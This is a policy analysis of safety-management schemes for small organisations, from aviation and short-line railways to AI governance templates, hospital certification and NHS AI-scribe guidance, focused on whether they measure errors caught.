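Smaller mishaps happen more often, but the number reported is hard to interpret because an SMS encourages staff to report them. If a firm's reports rise from five a year to 30, it may have become more dangerous, or its pilots may have started to trust the reporting system. A programme that aimed to reduce reports could easily do so by discouraging people from making them.

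### The assessors who visit small railways

About 600 small freight railways, known as short lines, connect American factories, farms and ports to the main network. The Short Line Safety Institute, a nonprofit, began as a pilot project funded by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). Since 2015 it has sent assessors to short lines that ask for a visit, to study their safety culture, meaning the shared values and behaviour that put safety ahead of competing demands.

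According to Luczak's *Safety Culture Assessments Show Areas of Strength, Opportunities*, assessors survey employees online, interview them on site, read the railway's safety documents and watch people work. Management receives a detailed evaluation against ten elements of safety culture. The visits are voluntary and confidential, and the institute does not punish anyone for what it finds. Employees can therefore tell an assessor about skipped brake tests without getting the railway fined.

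The assessors can also learn things that aren't in a railway's documents. For example, the FRA's (2025) review of assessments from 2024 reports that employees wanted more recognition for working safely in the field.

The institute's reach has grown slowly. It had completed 22 assessments by the end of 2016, according to the FRA (2018), and about 90 by September 2020, according to a news item on a personal blog, rstuartcih's *Safety Culture in the News* (2020). A later annual review by the FRA covered 18 reports. At 18 visits a year, assessing every short line once would take more than 30 years, even without the commuter, historic and tourist lines that assessors now also visit. A visit gives far more information than a form, but it cannot be sent to thousands of sites as a form can.

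The Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, has called the method "the most robust assessment model in the industry". Volpe is independent of the institute, but belongs to the same government department as the FRA, which supports the institute. A robust assessment also does not necessarily improve safety. The FRA's *Short Line Safety Institute* (2019) explains that the original design included follow-up after a visit, but the institute developed that part only in 2018. Until then, the institute assessed railways but largely left them to fix any problems themselves.

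The best evidence of a change in practice comes from ten railways that the institute assessed twice. Luczak reports in *Boost Safety Culture With Assessments (and Follow Through), FRA Report Finds* that safety culture improved at railways that followed the recommendations. This suggests that assessments help if managers act on them. But the sample was small, all ten railways had chosen to invite the assessors back, and there was no comparison group.

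No evaluation has yet linked the visits to fewer injuries. The short lines' trade association credits the institute, among other programmes, for good results in 2025, when 371 of the association's members reported no injuries serious enough for the federal count. *Short Lines Notch Record Safety Mark in 2025, ASLRRA Says* gives the industry's average as 2.24 such injuries per 200,000 working hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. At that rate, a railway with 20 employees would average 0.45 injuries a year and have none in about 64% of years. If a visit halved its risk, it would have none in about 80% of years. Most small railways will therefore report no such injuries in a given year, with or without a visit.

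### What helped in small workplaces

Researchers have looked for the same effects in small workshops, farms and shops. Hasle and Limborg (2006), in *A review of the literature on preventive occupational health and safety activities in small enterprises*, concluded that simple, cheap solutions spread through personal contact seemed to work best. They also complained that few studies had evaluated what interventions achieved, so their conclusion was closer to an informed judgement than a measured result.

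Breslin, Kyle and colleagues (2010) applied a stricter test in *Effectiveness of health and safety in small enterprises*, keeping only studies of medium or high quality. They searched in several languages, with no limit on publication date, for studies of interventions at businesses with 100 or fewer employees, and five qualified. Some of these interventions combined training with safety audits. Others also included engineering changes, such as a machine guard, and something to motivate staff. The review found moderate evidence that interventions had some effect and no evidence that they did harm, but only limited evidence that either combination improved safety outcomes. The reviewers did not consider this strong enough for firm recommendations.

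Five studies cannot show which part of a programme mattered. The programmes also provided much more than a form, including staff training and workplace checks. A consortium that cites this research in support of a downloadable hazard log is relying on results from more expensive programmes.

The broader literature is larger but not much easier to use. The research institute RAND Europe screened 2,147 reviews for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), and 53 met its criteria. These reviews were hard to combine because the underlying studies analyse interventions in very different ways.

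### OiRA and its half-finished assessments

The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) launched OiRA (Online interactive Risk Assessment) in 2011. It is the closest existing thing to a shared hazard log for very small firms. National authorities, employers and unions write each version for one trade in one country, such as Belgian hairdressers or Cypriot bakers. The owner answers yes or no to a list of statements about the workplace and chooses measures to address any problems. The software produces a report and an action plan. It is free, and some versions let users add their own risks.

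The number of assessments begun is a poor measure of how many firms have assessed their risks. EU-OSHA's *Unlocking prevention* counts 375 tools and more than 630,000 assessments "initiated". In Belgium, more than 30,000 had been begun by January 2025, according to Prevent's *OiRA tools* (2025). One in five of these had answers to at least 70% of the statements, while 63% had answers to fewer than 10%. Prevent, a Belgian institute that helped to write several of the tools, points out that some people open one only to look something up. They can still benefit without finishing the assessment, as a baker would who read about flour dust and bought a mask.

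The fullest figures on what users do in practice come from France. INRS, the national institute that develops the French tools, surveyed users who had agreed to be contacted, and 553 replied. INRS's *Enquête Utilisateurs OiRA* (2024) reports that 48% had used OiRA to write their firm's first risk assessment and 63% had finished in under four hours. It had helped them identify new risks, according to 87%, and 85% said they had put recommended measures in place, 26% fully and 59% partly. The most common measures were reorganising work, training staff and buying equipment.

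This is much better than the record of many templates, and OiRA is probably part of the reason. But the figures probably overstate its effect, because people who found the tool useless were less likely to agree to further contact or to answer, and nobody visited the firms to check for the new equipment. Among those who had not acted, the most common reason, given by 37%, was that the measures did not suit their firm, so even a tool written for one trade was too general for them.

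Employees often had little part in the risk assessment. INRS reports that 71% of respondents involved staff or managers, but that figure adds the 44% who worked with staff to the 27% who worked with managers. Respondents could choose both, so it may count some of them twice. Forty-two per cent said they did the assessment alone because they knew the risks. Only 16% shared the list of risks with their employees beforehand, although the tool offers it for that purpose and employees are the people most likely to notice a hazard missing from it.

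Interviews in France, Lithuania, Slovenia and Cyprus help to explain the variation. In *Risk assessment using OiRA at European workplaces*, Chowaniec and Wołosik (2025) found that most firms assessed risks mainly to satisfy the law, but that users still learned of hazards they had not considered. OiRA suited small, less dangerous workplaces best. Some Slovenian and Lithuanian users were reluctant to rely on it alone because they doubted whether inspectors would accept its output. Official approval would remove that doubt, but might also attract more people who only want the certificate.

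The action plan had most effect where someone made it part of the working week. EU-OSHA's full report on the interviews describes a French business that gave each employee one measure to carry out, and an optician's shop where the manager displayed the plan so the team could see its progress. Other firms did not always carry out the plan, and a few outside consultants who completed assessments for clients expected little follow-up. Hardly any users outside France added risks of their own (none in Lithuania and one in Cyprus). Some of these firms were using OiRA to double-check another assessment, so they may have recorded their own risks in that one.

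The sample probably makes OiRA look better than it is, because every firm in it was already active in safety, as the report acknowledges. None of this research measured injuries, so after 15 years and more than 630,000 assessments begun, the evidence for OiRA consists of what users have learned and what they say they changed.

### What carries over to AI

The four parts of an SMS transfer easily to a medical practice with an AI scribe. A partner takes responsibility, the practice assesses the hazards, somebody tests whether doctors catch errors in the drafts, and the doctors hear the results. The American rule also requires an operator that finds a hazard to notify any organisation it deals with that could address the hazard. A practice could adopt that duty with little effort by telling its supplier and the other practices in its consortium whenever the scribe adds an allergy that nobody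 mentioned.

The single-pilot exceptions are a good model for the smallest deployers. A therapist who works alone does not need a safety committee or a procedure for reporting to themselves, but still needs to compare some of the AI's drafts with what the client said. Dropping the committee and the reporting procedure leaves more time for that comparison.

Confidential reporting is harder to adapt to small organisations. In a practice with nine doctors, everyone will guess who reported that a colleague signs drafts without reading them. The short-line assessors can help with this because they come from outside and visit many sites, so they can describe a problem an employee has raised without identifying its source. Assessors could visit medical practices too, though only a sample of them.

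Aviation also has institutions that AI deployers may lack. A crash is impossible to overlook, and professional investigators spend months establishing its cause. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report lesser mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. A wrong dose that an AI scribe enters in a patient's notes may go unnoticed for years, and the doctor who finds it may be unable to tell that the scribe wrote it. Pilots also share their passengers' danger, whereas a doctor who skims a draft is not harmed by a wrong dose in it.

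AI also changes faster than the technology these programmes cover. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a limit for landing at a mountain airstrip remains valid until the runway or the aircraft changes, and OiRA's advice about ladders will still be correct next year. But a supplier can replace the model behind an AI scribe overnight, so an AI deployer has to repeat the assurance part of the cycle much more often than a charter firm does, with fewer staff who understand the equipment.

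AI deployers have a large advantage because their errors are common enough to count. If one draft in 200 contains a dangerous error, as in the earlier example, and nine doctors write 25 notes each a day, the scribe produces about one such draft every day, so the practice does not have to wait 125 years for evidence. Suppose 50 practices of this size ran the test with a total of 4,500 planted errors, and doctors missed 20% of them. If training then cut the share missed to 17%, a 15% reduction, a second round of tests would probably detect it. The imaginary charter industry needed more than 40 years of accident records on each side of an improvement that size to detect it. However, doctors may perform better in tests than in their ordinary work.

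## What do the templates and certificates offered to AI deployers check?

Few of the templates and certificates now offered to AI deployers involve much counting of errors, although deployers can count errors far more easily than charter airlines can count crashes. Mostly the deployer adopts a policy, collects statements from its supplier and names the people responsible. The supplier's statements can still be valuable, because a small organisation has trouble getting them by itself.

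### Towns that ask suppliers together

In 2023, companies hesitated to answer when officials in San José, California, asked about privacy and data use in their AI products. Officials elsewhere had the same concerns, and about 50 public agencies held a first meeting that November, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. The coalition had more than 150 agencies when it published its first templates in March 2024 (GovAI Coalition, 2024) and more than 850 in August 2025 (GovAI Coalition, 2025). It had over 900 agencies and 3,000 individual members by April 2026, when San José's council voted to make it an independent non-profit, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026).

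A single town has little leverage, because a supplier loses less by turning away one small customer than by answering awkward questions. Suppose each agency brings a supplier $10,000 in profit, and candid answers would cost it $100,000 in lawyers' time and lost sales. The supplier would lose $90,000 by refusing nine agencies that insist on answers, which is less than answering would cost, but it would lose $110,000 by refusing eleven.

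The number of agencies that would actually refuse to buy therefore matters more than the number of members. If 900 agencies ask but only 1% of them would refuse, the supplier risks losing $90,000 and doesn't answer. If 2% would refuse, it risks losing $180,000 and answers. Every other agency can then read the answers for free, including those that would have bought anyway.

The GovAI Coalition asks suppliers to complete its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which lists each function of the product, the configuration options and default settings, the intended use and the training data. Suppliers completing Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* also describe the conditions in which the system performs poorly, the errors it can make and what makes them more likely. The county's form includes an impact assessment, with questions about how the tool is monitored and whether a person can override it.

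The weakness is that suppliers report on themselves. A supplier can fill the box on errors with "outputs may occasionally contain inaccuracies", which is true of every AI product. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a qualitative study of the FactSheet, points out that there is little evidence on how people produce, interpret and use such documents. Publication gives suppliers some reason to be accurate, since rivals and researchers can challenge a false answer. The GovAI Coalition warned suppliers on an early version, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, that it might make their answers public.

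By August 2025 the coalition had collected more than 50 completed FactSheets. They help a town that wants one of those products, and no small town could have collected them alone. But they cover a small part of the market, since one review found 118 AI scribes in Britain.

### What a town clerk has to fill in

A town of 8,000 people that wants an AI tool to draft its council minutes could start with the GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), a template in which "[Agency]" marks the places for the town's name. The town's main decision is which uses of AI to ban. The coalition advises new members to agree on their "red lines" and then confirm with each department that nobody is already crossing them. The town clerk would therefore have to ask the police what software they use, and might find that they already use AI in a way the town wants to ban.

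Under the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), the town must also review every new technology purchase or data project that involves AI. The coalition tells members to identify people for this in cybersecurity, law, purchasing and technology leadership, plus an "AI Expert" who can learn the subject on the job. One person may fill several roles, which is realistic, but in a town this small the clerk who wants the minutes tool may also review it.

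The coalition sets out seven steps for a new member, from reading its framework to sharing a finished policy. None of the steps is a product test, although the coalition publishes a separate guide to metrics. The clerk could run a useful test in an evening by giving the tool a recording of an old meeting and comparing its draft with the approved minutes.

The set also includes a vendor agreement, meant to hold suppliers to an agency's expectations. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists it among several model agreements, but warns that even a strict contract does not rule out problems and that unrealistic demands about accuracy or transparency can make a negotiation fail. A small town might do better to attach the supplier's own FactSheet answers to the contract, because the supplier would find it hard to call its own answers unreasonable.

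The incident response plan depends most on local detail. If the minutes tool records a planning application as approved when the council refused it, somebody has to correct the published minutes and phone the applicant. A national template can include a space for that person's name, but the clerk has to fill it in.

The coalition reports that members have written policies based on the templates, but does not say how many have done so or how much they changed the text. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, a University of North Carolina blog about local government law, says that a number of American government AI policies share substantially similar terms, some of them impractical, illogical or unnecessary. Its first recommendation is "Don't just copy and paste." This is one person's impression, and the post does not trace the terms to any particular template.

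The author also criticises policies that sort uses of AI into low, medium and high risk without telling employees what they may do. For example, a clerk who reads that drafting minutes is "medium risk" still doesn't know whether they may use AI for it.

Asking a chatbot for a policy did not solve the problem. ChatGPT's 28-section draft for an imaginary North Carolina government specified which uses to ban, which the government is supposed to decide itself.

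People who write templates can also overlook leftover text. The file of the coalition's March 2024 report still contains a paragraph about companies using annual reports to document cash flow and marketing strategies, apparently sample text from a design template.

### A certificate for the hospital and not for its AI

American hospitals can go beyond adopting a template and have an outside body certify how they manage AI. The scheme began with *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). CHAI is a membership body, and some critics question its independence. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

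The advice on monitoring is the most relevant to a small hospital. Before buying, the hospital should ask how the supplier tested the tool and whether the supplier would validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. After launch, the hospital should test the tool regularly, compare its output with known answers, and report continuing errors to its leaders and the supplier. The guidance sets no sample size, acceptable error rate or interval between tests. Hospitals differ too much for one number to suit all of them, but a hospital without a statistician needs at least a worked example.

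The Joint Commission and CHAI want AI tools checked more often the closer they are to decisions about patients, so tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with documentation. A hospital could therefore decide that its AI scribe needs only periodic checks, although a false allergy in a note can change what the next doctor prescribes.

The guidance also allows hospitals to rely on their suppliers' monitoring dashboards, whereas NHS England wants monitoring to be independent of the manufacturer. The American approach is cheaper for a hospital with no analysts, but a supplier's dashboard may leave out errors the supplier has not thought to measure.

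The two bodies recommend voluntary, confidential reporting of incidents to an independent organisation that can share the lessons. If hospitals reported to it, this would help with hazards that a common template had missed.

CHAI published more detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched its certificate about a week later. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certificate is voluntary and open to hospitals, health systems and critical access hospitals (small rural hospitals). Its standards cover governance, data management, bias, monitoring and validation, and training and transparency. The Joint Commission does not validate or certify any AI product. A patient who sees the certificate learns that the hospital has a system for checking its AI, but not how well the AI scribe or the sepsis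 warning performed in those checks.

Certifying a hospital's checks is sensible because a hospital with good checks can respond when a supplier changes its model, whereas a product certificate might no longer apply. The certification's value depends on how the Joint Commission's surveyors verify the checks. A hospital could have written checks that its staff don't carry out, like the law firms whose staff ignored their own process for assessing clients. To test for this, a surveyor could pick one AI tool from the hospital's inventory, ask for its latest test result and then ask what the staff changed because of it.

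Healthcare Innovation's account of the launch does not explain how surveyors work, and it gives neither a price nor the number of certified hospitals. The price matters most to the smallest hospitals, because a fee that is minor for a 400-bed hospital could use up a 25-bed hospital's entire budget for testing AI.

The first hospitals to apply will probably be those that already manage AI well, so later comparisons between certified and uncertified hospitals will have to allow for this selection effect.

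### CHAI's advice to community clinics

Community health centres, which treat many of America's poorer patients, have fewer staff for this work than most hospitals. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation to centres in New York, acknowledges their stretched compliance teams, high staff turnover and weak bargaining position with suppliers. It says CHAI's worksheets and checklists suit small organisations.

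The presentation suggests four first steps in each of the playbooks' eight areas, or 32 in all. Only two of them, setting up performance alerts and assessing tools for bias on the clinic's own population, plainly involve measuring how an AI tool performs. Many of the others are organisational, such as appointing a lead or chief AI officer, forming a committee from several departments and tracking who has completed training. A clinic with 15 employees could spend months on these before anyone checked a draft note.

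CHAI's description of the full AI lifecycle covers testing better. Its six stages include local validation where applicable, a small pilot, and a "silent" evaluation, in which the AI runs on real cases but staff do not act on its output. A clinic short of time would benefit from starting with these tests and forming the committee later.

CHAI also offers a risk-rating tool, which clinics use to score an AI product as low, medium or high on several factors. For human oversight, the score is "low" if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, "medium" if the review is optional and "high" if there is none. An AI scribe would score "low" at any clinic where doctors must approve each draft. The careful and rushed practices in the earlier example would therefore get the same score for oversight, despite their very different miss rates. A question about what share of planted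 errors the doctors caught in the last test would distinguish the two.

CHAI's materials are free, but their Creative Commons licence does not let users distribute modified versions. A clinic may adapt a worksheet for itself, but it would need CHAI's permission to publish an improved one for other clinics. The GovAI Coalition instead asks its members to upload their adapted policies so that others can learn from them, which is a better way to find what the original left out.

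### A general practice works through the NHS documents

The English practice with nine doctors can start with NHS England's registry of scribe suppliers. HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) reported the registry's launch in January, and by October NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers.

NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) lists ten items that a supplier had to submit to join at the outset. The items included prices, safety and data-protection documents, evidence of benefit in the NHS, an account of the product's accuracy and bias, and demonstration videos of up to three minutes each. A purchasing team checks that nothing is missing and gives feedback on the videos. NHS organisations can then see the documents.

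This saves the practice many follow-up requests and partly provides the shared collection of product safety reports that Oskrochi and colleagues wanted. But someone at the practice still has to read the document on accuracy and ask whether the test patients spoke like the practice's own patients.

The registry's rules have also become harder to follow. NHS England revised its notice to suppliers on 29 July 2026, the day the MHRA announced that some scribes are not medical devices. The new version, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, no longer lists medical device registration among the things suppliers must demonstrate, but its opening paragraph still says they must have it. A practice manager therefore cannot tell from the notice whether registration is required.

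NHS England's *Software Risk Management in GP Practices* (2025), a pack from its South East region, includes an eight-stage checklist with a progress figure beside each stage. The practice manager defines what the practice needs, compares suppliers, chooses a purchasing route, and then starts the data-protection, clinical safety and IT assessments together. The manager then agrees a contract, preferably with a break clause after six months, and updates the practice's records. The final step, marked "100% complete", is to put the review dates of the compliance documents in a diary. No stage consists of trying the software or comparing its output with what a patient said.

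The most useful page is a chart of who does what. When a practice buys software for itself, it has to find or write the data-protection and clinical safety assessments, sign them, carry out the local safety measures and arrange the contract. The regional team admits that accountability for different tasks is ambiguous and asks the regional boards to clarify it. The file contains two versions of the chart. One makes the practice accountable for getting a clinical safety officer to review the paperwork, while the other has only question marks. The pack lists clinical safety support as a "limited service" in all seven areas it covers, so a practice may have to pay for its own.

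Later in 2025 the same regional team surveyed suppliers to find out which AI products practices were using. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025) confirmed AI scribes in 222 practices, but had information on only two of the five scribes it asked about. Some suppliers sent full safety evidence, while others sent replies such as "we comply with all requirements". No regional board had commissioned any of the products, so each practice was responsible for its own checks. The survey did not ask practices what they had done with the pack, so it cannot show whether the pack helped.

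### The missing hazard log

The practice can use NHS England's national form, the *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA*, for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) the law requires. There is no national equivalent yet for the hazard log. In the July 2026 version of its guidance, NHS England still wrote that example hazard logs and safety cases would appear in "early 2026". NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) gives a looser timetable, with further guidance due throughout 2026 and 2027.

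In the meantime a supplier may offer its own template. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for an app that records patients' consent to treatment, has blanks for the healthcare organisation's name but already concludes that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and that "no further mitigation is required at this time". The company knows its product, and it lists separately the safety measures that the organisation must take. But the conclusion holds only if the organisation has taken them, which the company could not know when it wrote the template. A practice with a document like this should start by deleting the conclusion, and write its own at the end.

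One Care, a federation of general practices around Bristol, produced the toolkit *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in General Practice* (2025) after a pilot in 51 practices. It asks practice leaders to review the hazard log weekly at first and then at least fortnightly, and to let a few volunteers try the scribe before everyone else. But four of its six "must-haves" before going live concern data protection and consent. The other two are the hazard log and a plan to evaluate benefits.

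The sample questions for that evaluation are about eye contact with patients, stress and time spent on administration. A practice could complete it and find its doctors happier without learning how often the scribe invents a symptom. The toolkit's draft policy also calls for anonymised patient data "where possible", which is little help with a tool that listens to the patient. The section on monitoring still contains the instruction "Insert a local case study in this section to demonstrate value."

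### A template that requires a pilot

The NHS programme for scribes in South West England has the most demanding set of documents. Wessex LMCs' *System-level and pilot approach to clinical risk management for primary care* describes six templates for a group of practices that want to use a scribe for the same purpose. The practices first agree who will represent them, then go through a log of known hazards, write down what they want to learn and plan a controlled pilot with real patients. During the pilot they record any new hazards, and afterwards they decide whether a wider launch is justified.

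The sixth template is the Local Implementation Document. In it, the group lists the controls that only an individual practice can apply, and each practice enters its evidence that it has applied them. For example, if the group decides that doctors must check every draft before saving it, the nine-doctor practice has to show how it makes sure they do, even when it is busy. The results of a planted-error test would be good evidence. The document is also meant to guide the doctors who use the scribe.

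Under the programme, a practice that was not in the group cannot claim the group's risk assessment as its own. It may use the findings, but it must record that it has done so, explain why, and accept responsibility for any harm.

Two weak points remain. The guidance lets each group decide what its pilot should measure, so a group could count minutes saved without counting errors. And in Roche's *Digital Clinical Safety and AVT*, a presentation by the programme's safety officer, practices need do nothing further about a hazard once the group has judged the remaining risk acceptable. This avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but if the group's workshop misjudges a hazard, no one at the practices has been asked to look at it again.

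### The schemes side by side

Small firms outside government and healthcare may have no scheme written for their sector. The UK government drafted a voluntary self-assessment questionnaire for them, AI Management Essentials, and consulted on it between November 2024 and January 2025. A firm answers questions about its own procedures, starting with whether it keeps a complete record of the AI systems it develops and uses. The draft covers how a firm manages AI and does not assess its products. Nobody checks the answers, though completing the questionnaire can show a firm that it uses more AI tools than it thought.

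| Scheme | What comes ready-made | What is local | Who checks | Evidence offered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI templates | Policy, handbook and contract wording; questions for suppliers | Banned uses, names, reviews of purchases | The agency itself | Membership; more than 50 FactSheets |
| CHAI playbooks | Worksheets, checklists, example policy | List of AI tools, risk ratings, monitoring | The organisation itself | More than 100 organisations helped to write them |
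| Joint Commission certificate | Standards | Policies, monitoring, training | The Joint Commission | A hospital executive's endorsement at the launch |
| NHS scribe registry | Suppliers' documents | All decisions about safety at the site | A purchasing team, for completeness only | 30 suppliers listed |
| South East software pack | Checklist and chart of duties | Assessments and signatures | Data-protection and safety officers, where available | A survey of suppliers, not practices |
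| South West pilot templates | Known hazards and shared controls | Evidence that the practice applies its controls | A safety officer, then the practice's partners | Practices report pilot findings to the programme |
| AI Management Essentials (draft) | Questions | Answers about the firm's procedures | The firm itself | None at the draft stage |

None of the evidence in the last column measures whether deployers catch more errors or harm fewer people. Membership and downloads are especially weak evidence, because an agency can join a coalition and never open its templates. A long list of suppliers may even mean the entry requirements are easy to meet.

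NHS England could get better evidence cheaply, because it has not yet released its example hazard logs. It could recruit 100 general practices that use AI scribes, give the logs to 50 of them chosen at random, and run the planted-error test at all 100 six months later. If nine doctors at each practice were each tested on ten errors, the trial would probably detect a fall in the share of missed errors from 20% to 14%, even if some practices were much more careful than others. The other 50 practices could then get the logs, with any corrections the first 50 had suggested.

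## What do peer networks and expert hubs add to documents?

A practice manager can learn from an example hazard log that an AI scribe sometimes invents symptoms, but may still not know how to test for this, what error rate is normal or how hard to press the supplier. Someone who has done this before can often help in a half-hour call. In a community of practice, that person is a peer at a similar organisation. In a hub-and-spoke network, an expert centre (the hub) gives practical help to many small organisations (the spokes).

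### What colleagues know and what experts know

Members of a community of practice, a concept from Etienne Wenger's work, tell each other things that people seldom write down, for example that doctors read an AI scribe's drafts carefully for two weeks and then began to skim. Meetings cost little, but the group can share only what its members have learned. If none of them has tested a scribe, they can only exchange opinions about it.

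Hubs can fill that gap. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, propose a network in which a coordinating centre assesses the needs of each spoke, an organisation seeking help, and connects it with suitable hubs. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis might get help from a law firm, a university and another hospital that has used such software. The spokes would tell the hubs what goes wrong in practice.

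Duke University's experience with its own software is an example of what a hub can teach. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes a Duke model for predicting sepsis in children, which scored a respectable AUROC of 0.86 on recent patients. The team then ran a silent evaluation for two months. They expected two alarms a day and got 30, because the model raised an alarm for almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival. They attributed this to label leakage, where the development data contain clues to the answer that the model won't have in real use. A clinic that saw only the score would have no reason to suspect a problem, but a mentor from Duke would know to suggest a silent evaluation.

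Colleagues and experts can help with most of a deployer's tasks, though each leaves some work for the site:

| Task | Colleagues elsewhere can offer | An expert hub can offer | The site still has to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a product | Their experience of the supplier after the sale | Help with reading the supplier's test results | Decide which problem it wants to solve |
| Assess hazards | Hazards they found themselves | A trained person to question the staff | Look at its own rooms, staff and patients |
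| Test the tool | Their own results, for comparison | A test design and help with the statistics | Run the test |
| Train staff | Habits that work on a busy day | Courses and materials | Give staff the time |
| Monitor | Early warning of a bad update | Software and an analyst | Act on the results |
| Stop using it | An account of how they went back to typing | A review of the contract | Make the decision |

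Membership figures can make a community look much busier than it is. *The AI4GH Community of Practice* (Guedes de Almeida, Rumi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for people who work on AI for health in poorer countries. Its website has 10,046 registered members but recorded only 14,377 "engaged sessions" in three years, fewer than one and a half per member. Users downloaded its 128 documents 1,056 times. Smaller working groups and workshops are probably more useful. Guedes de Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their figures count activity and do not show whether anyone's practice changed, and they plan to study this from the fifth year.

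### Five organisations get a year of help

The Health AI Partnership, a community of practice that Duke coordinates, has tried a hub-and-spoke approach to helping small organisations deploy AI. Its practice network ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and helped four community health centres and one community hospital, each of which had chosen an AI tool, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report*. Health centres in Arizona and Texas wanted AI scribes, one in Minneapolis wanted to predict missed appointments, and one in San Diego wanted to screen diabetic patients for eye disease. The hospital, WakeMed in North Carolina, chose the second version of Epic's sepsis model, whose first version had scored poorly in an outside test.

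The help was free and unusually generous. Duke and ten other organisations acted as hubs. Sites had mentors, a library of templates, and a project plan that ran from choosing a problem to retiring the tool. They could ask the Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper questions at monthly office hours. Epic usefully taught them to use its free software for evaluating models, but it also made the tools that two of the five sites wanted to evaluate.

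By the end, three sites had piloted their tools and two were preparing to. All five had decided to tell patients about the AI, and the hubs helped sites set up teams to oversee it. In a survey afterwards, participants reported a 53% increase in their organisations' knowledge of AI, and 89% rated it medium or high. These figures are self-assessments by people who had just received a year of free help. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes the 89% as a share of "Spoke teams", but that is impossible with five teams, so it presumably means individuals.

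None of these results shows how often the tools made errors or whether staff caught them. An independent evaluation was under way in October 2025, but Gulamali and colleagues had no findings to report from it.

Health AI Partnership's *Beyond the Hype* explains that the Minneapolis clinic's plan to predict missed appointments was delayed during the year, so the team instead worked on how the clinic would evaluate, pilot and track any AI tool. This would count as a failure if success meant installing a tool, but it may have been the right decision. If a clinic uses such predictions to double-book appointments, the patients who miss the most appointments could wait longest, and they may be the ones with the worst transport. On the other hand, governance without a tool to govern can easily become another set of documents. A better test will be whether the clinic responds to the next sales pitch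 by asking for evidence it would not have asked for before.

The Arizona organisation, North Country HealthCare, had more basic problems. It runs 13 small rural clinics, where clinicians were already using free AI tools, including ChatGPT, on their own. Jennifer Cortes, a doctor there, wanted some safeguards for this. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports that the clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost daily. The supplier of their record system was ending support for the version they used, and replacing it would take about a year. The chief information officer and the compliance director left after the programme began. When the remaining staff started on rules for AI, they found that their general data rules were not in order and had to begin with those.

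"We can't even adopt any of this stuff," Cortes said of the innovations she kept hearing about. The mentors could review documents in place of the missing compliance director, but they couldn't fix the internet connection. Cortes and a colleague built AI governance from scratch while trying to introduce the scribe at a single clinic, and they later gave a talk about the work. Health AI Partnership's *The Little Clinic That Could* presents the effort as a story of determination.

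San Ysidro Health, the San Diego centre, had tried to introduce AI once before and failed. "It wasn't the vendor, it was us," said Sonia Tucker, one of its vice-presidents (Stewart, 2025, *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI*). Before the second attempt, the centre worked on its workplace culture, persuaded its chief executive and set up rules for AI and data. Even good safety documents from a supplier would not have revealed that the centre was unready.

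### State associations as hubs

America has roughly 1,500 community health centres and about 6,200 hospitals. At five sites a year, the network would need 300 years to reach the health centres alone. Gulamali and colleagues want trained spokes to become hubs. If each trained site could train one more every year, the total would pass 1,500 within nine years. But the first five sites had help from 11 organisations, and a clinic that has just lost its compliance director cannot mentor another.

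State associations can grow faster because they already work with the clinics. The Iowa Primary Care Association supports 14 health centres with records, data and training. Kari Pape Rosentrater, its director of technology, says in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026) that teams at first "didn't even know what questions to ask" about AI. The association used CHAI's materials to address this, then wrote playbooks that each centre can adapt. It does not prescribe roles, since one person in a small centre may have several. One centre is trying a tool that reschedules appointments, and the others are watching its results.

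The association looks first at AI built into the centres' record systems, which it regards as already integrated and tested, and often cheaper. This saves work, but Epic's first sepsis model and the faulty QRISK2 calculator were also built into record systems. The association describes early benefits of less after-hours work for doctors and time saved for staff, but gives no error rates.

Adaptable playbooks also produce uneven results. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that the business units of one multinational interpreted the same central principles differently. A state association has less authority over its members than a head office has over its business units, so it needs to visit members to find out what they have done with the playbook.

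In Massachusetts, the state association asks health centres to invite its staff to their meetings with AI suppliers, which gives a clinic manager someone in the room who may have heard the same pitch elsewhere. The association also publishes a list of "vetted" suppliers. According to Mass League's *Shaping AI, Together*, the criteria are that several centres use the product and that the supplier offers a low price, a pilot or a promised return. They don't require anyone to have measured the product's errors. South Carolina's network has gone further and launched its own AI risk model, according to Health AI Partnership's *Predict. Prevent. Perform*, so its members will need someone else to check it.

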